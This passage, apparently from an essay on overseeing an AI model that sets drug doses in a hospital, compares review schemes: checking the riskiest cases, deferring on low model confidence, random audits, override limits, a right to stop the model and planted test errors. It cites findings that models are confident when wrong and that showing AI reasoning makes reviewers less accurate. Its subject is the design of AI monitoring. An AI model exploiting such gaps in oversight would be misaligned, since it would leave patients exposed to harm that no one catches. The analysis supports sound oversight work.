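|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10,290 |
| All, with any change allowed | 10,000 | 8 | 2,490 |
| All, with changes only for clear errors | 10,000 | 8 | 2,310 |
| Only the riskiest drugs | 1,000 | 6.4 | 3,910 |
| A random sample | 500 | 0.4 | 9,900 |

A pharmacist who reviews only the riskiest drugs prevents 62% of the harm with a tenth of the work. This may also keep the pharmacist more alert. The model makes a dangerous error on these prescriptions about once in 125 doses instead of once in 1,000, and Margondai and colleagues note that people become less vigilant when they monitor a system that rarely fails.

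The hospital could instead choose the cases in which the model is least confident. Jain and colleagues tested this approach by having raters check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual accuracy. An AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters, so the replacement rule would have excluded the people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

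However, the reported accuracies imply that more than half of the AI's errors were in the other 1,638 sentences, where it was more confident and nobody would have checked them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* also found that choosing between human and AI answers by confidence gave little or no benefit. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. A hospital that wants to catch dangerous overdoses should therefore choose which cases to check by how much harm an error could do, not by the model's confidence alone.

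Random audits prevent little harm directly, but they can reveal that a model has started to fail in an unexpected way. In a normal year with 10 overdoses, auditing 500 prescriptions has about a one in three chance of catching at least one. If a software update increased the number of overdoses to 100, the chance would rise to 98%. The hospital could then stop the model or review every dose until it found the cause.

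Allowing a pharmacist to change a dose only to correct a clear error reduces the damage if the pharmacist often overrules correct doses. This rule is similar to the exception for certainty in the no-free-lunch theorem, in which one member decides unless another is completely sure. The hospital would have to define a clear error in advance, for example as a dose above the published maximum. But this limit could also prevent the pharmacist from acting on a problem nobody had anticipated.

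A separate right to stop the model would address that problem. The hospital could give it to the pharmacist, the nurse in charge and a manager who answers for patient safety, however accurately they set doses. To limit the harm from a mistaken stop, someone else could review each stop within an hour and decide whether to restart the model. This arrangement works only if the hospital still has people who can set doses by hand. A right to stop also suits systems that act too fast for anyone to approve each action, since people can set limits in advance and switch the system off if it exceeds them.

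The information shown to reviewers also affects their accuracy. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's judgment and reasoning, the raters were less accurate than without help on sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from sources avoided this problem. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, this kind of help raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and had no clear effect when it was wrong. With this help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Once the raters had more practice, though, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, judgment and confidence made them less accurate. A hospital would need to keep testing its display as its staff gained experience.

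The hospital could test how effective its overseers are by planting known errors among the cases, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. About 10 real overdoses occur each year, too few to measure the pharmacist's detection rate. The hospital could add 50 fake prescriptions with dangerous doses, making sure that none reached a patient. If the pharmacist caught 40, the true detection rate would probably be between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. A pharmacist who missed most of them shouldn't be the main check on the model, even if they scored higher than the model at setting doses.
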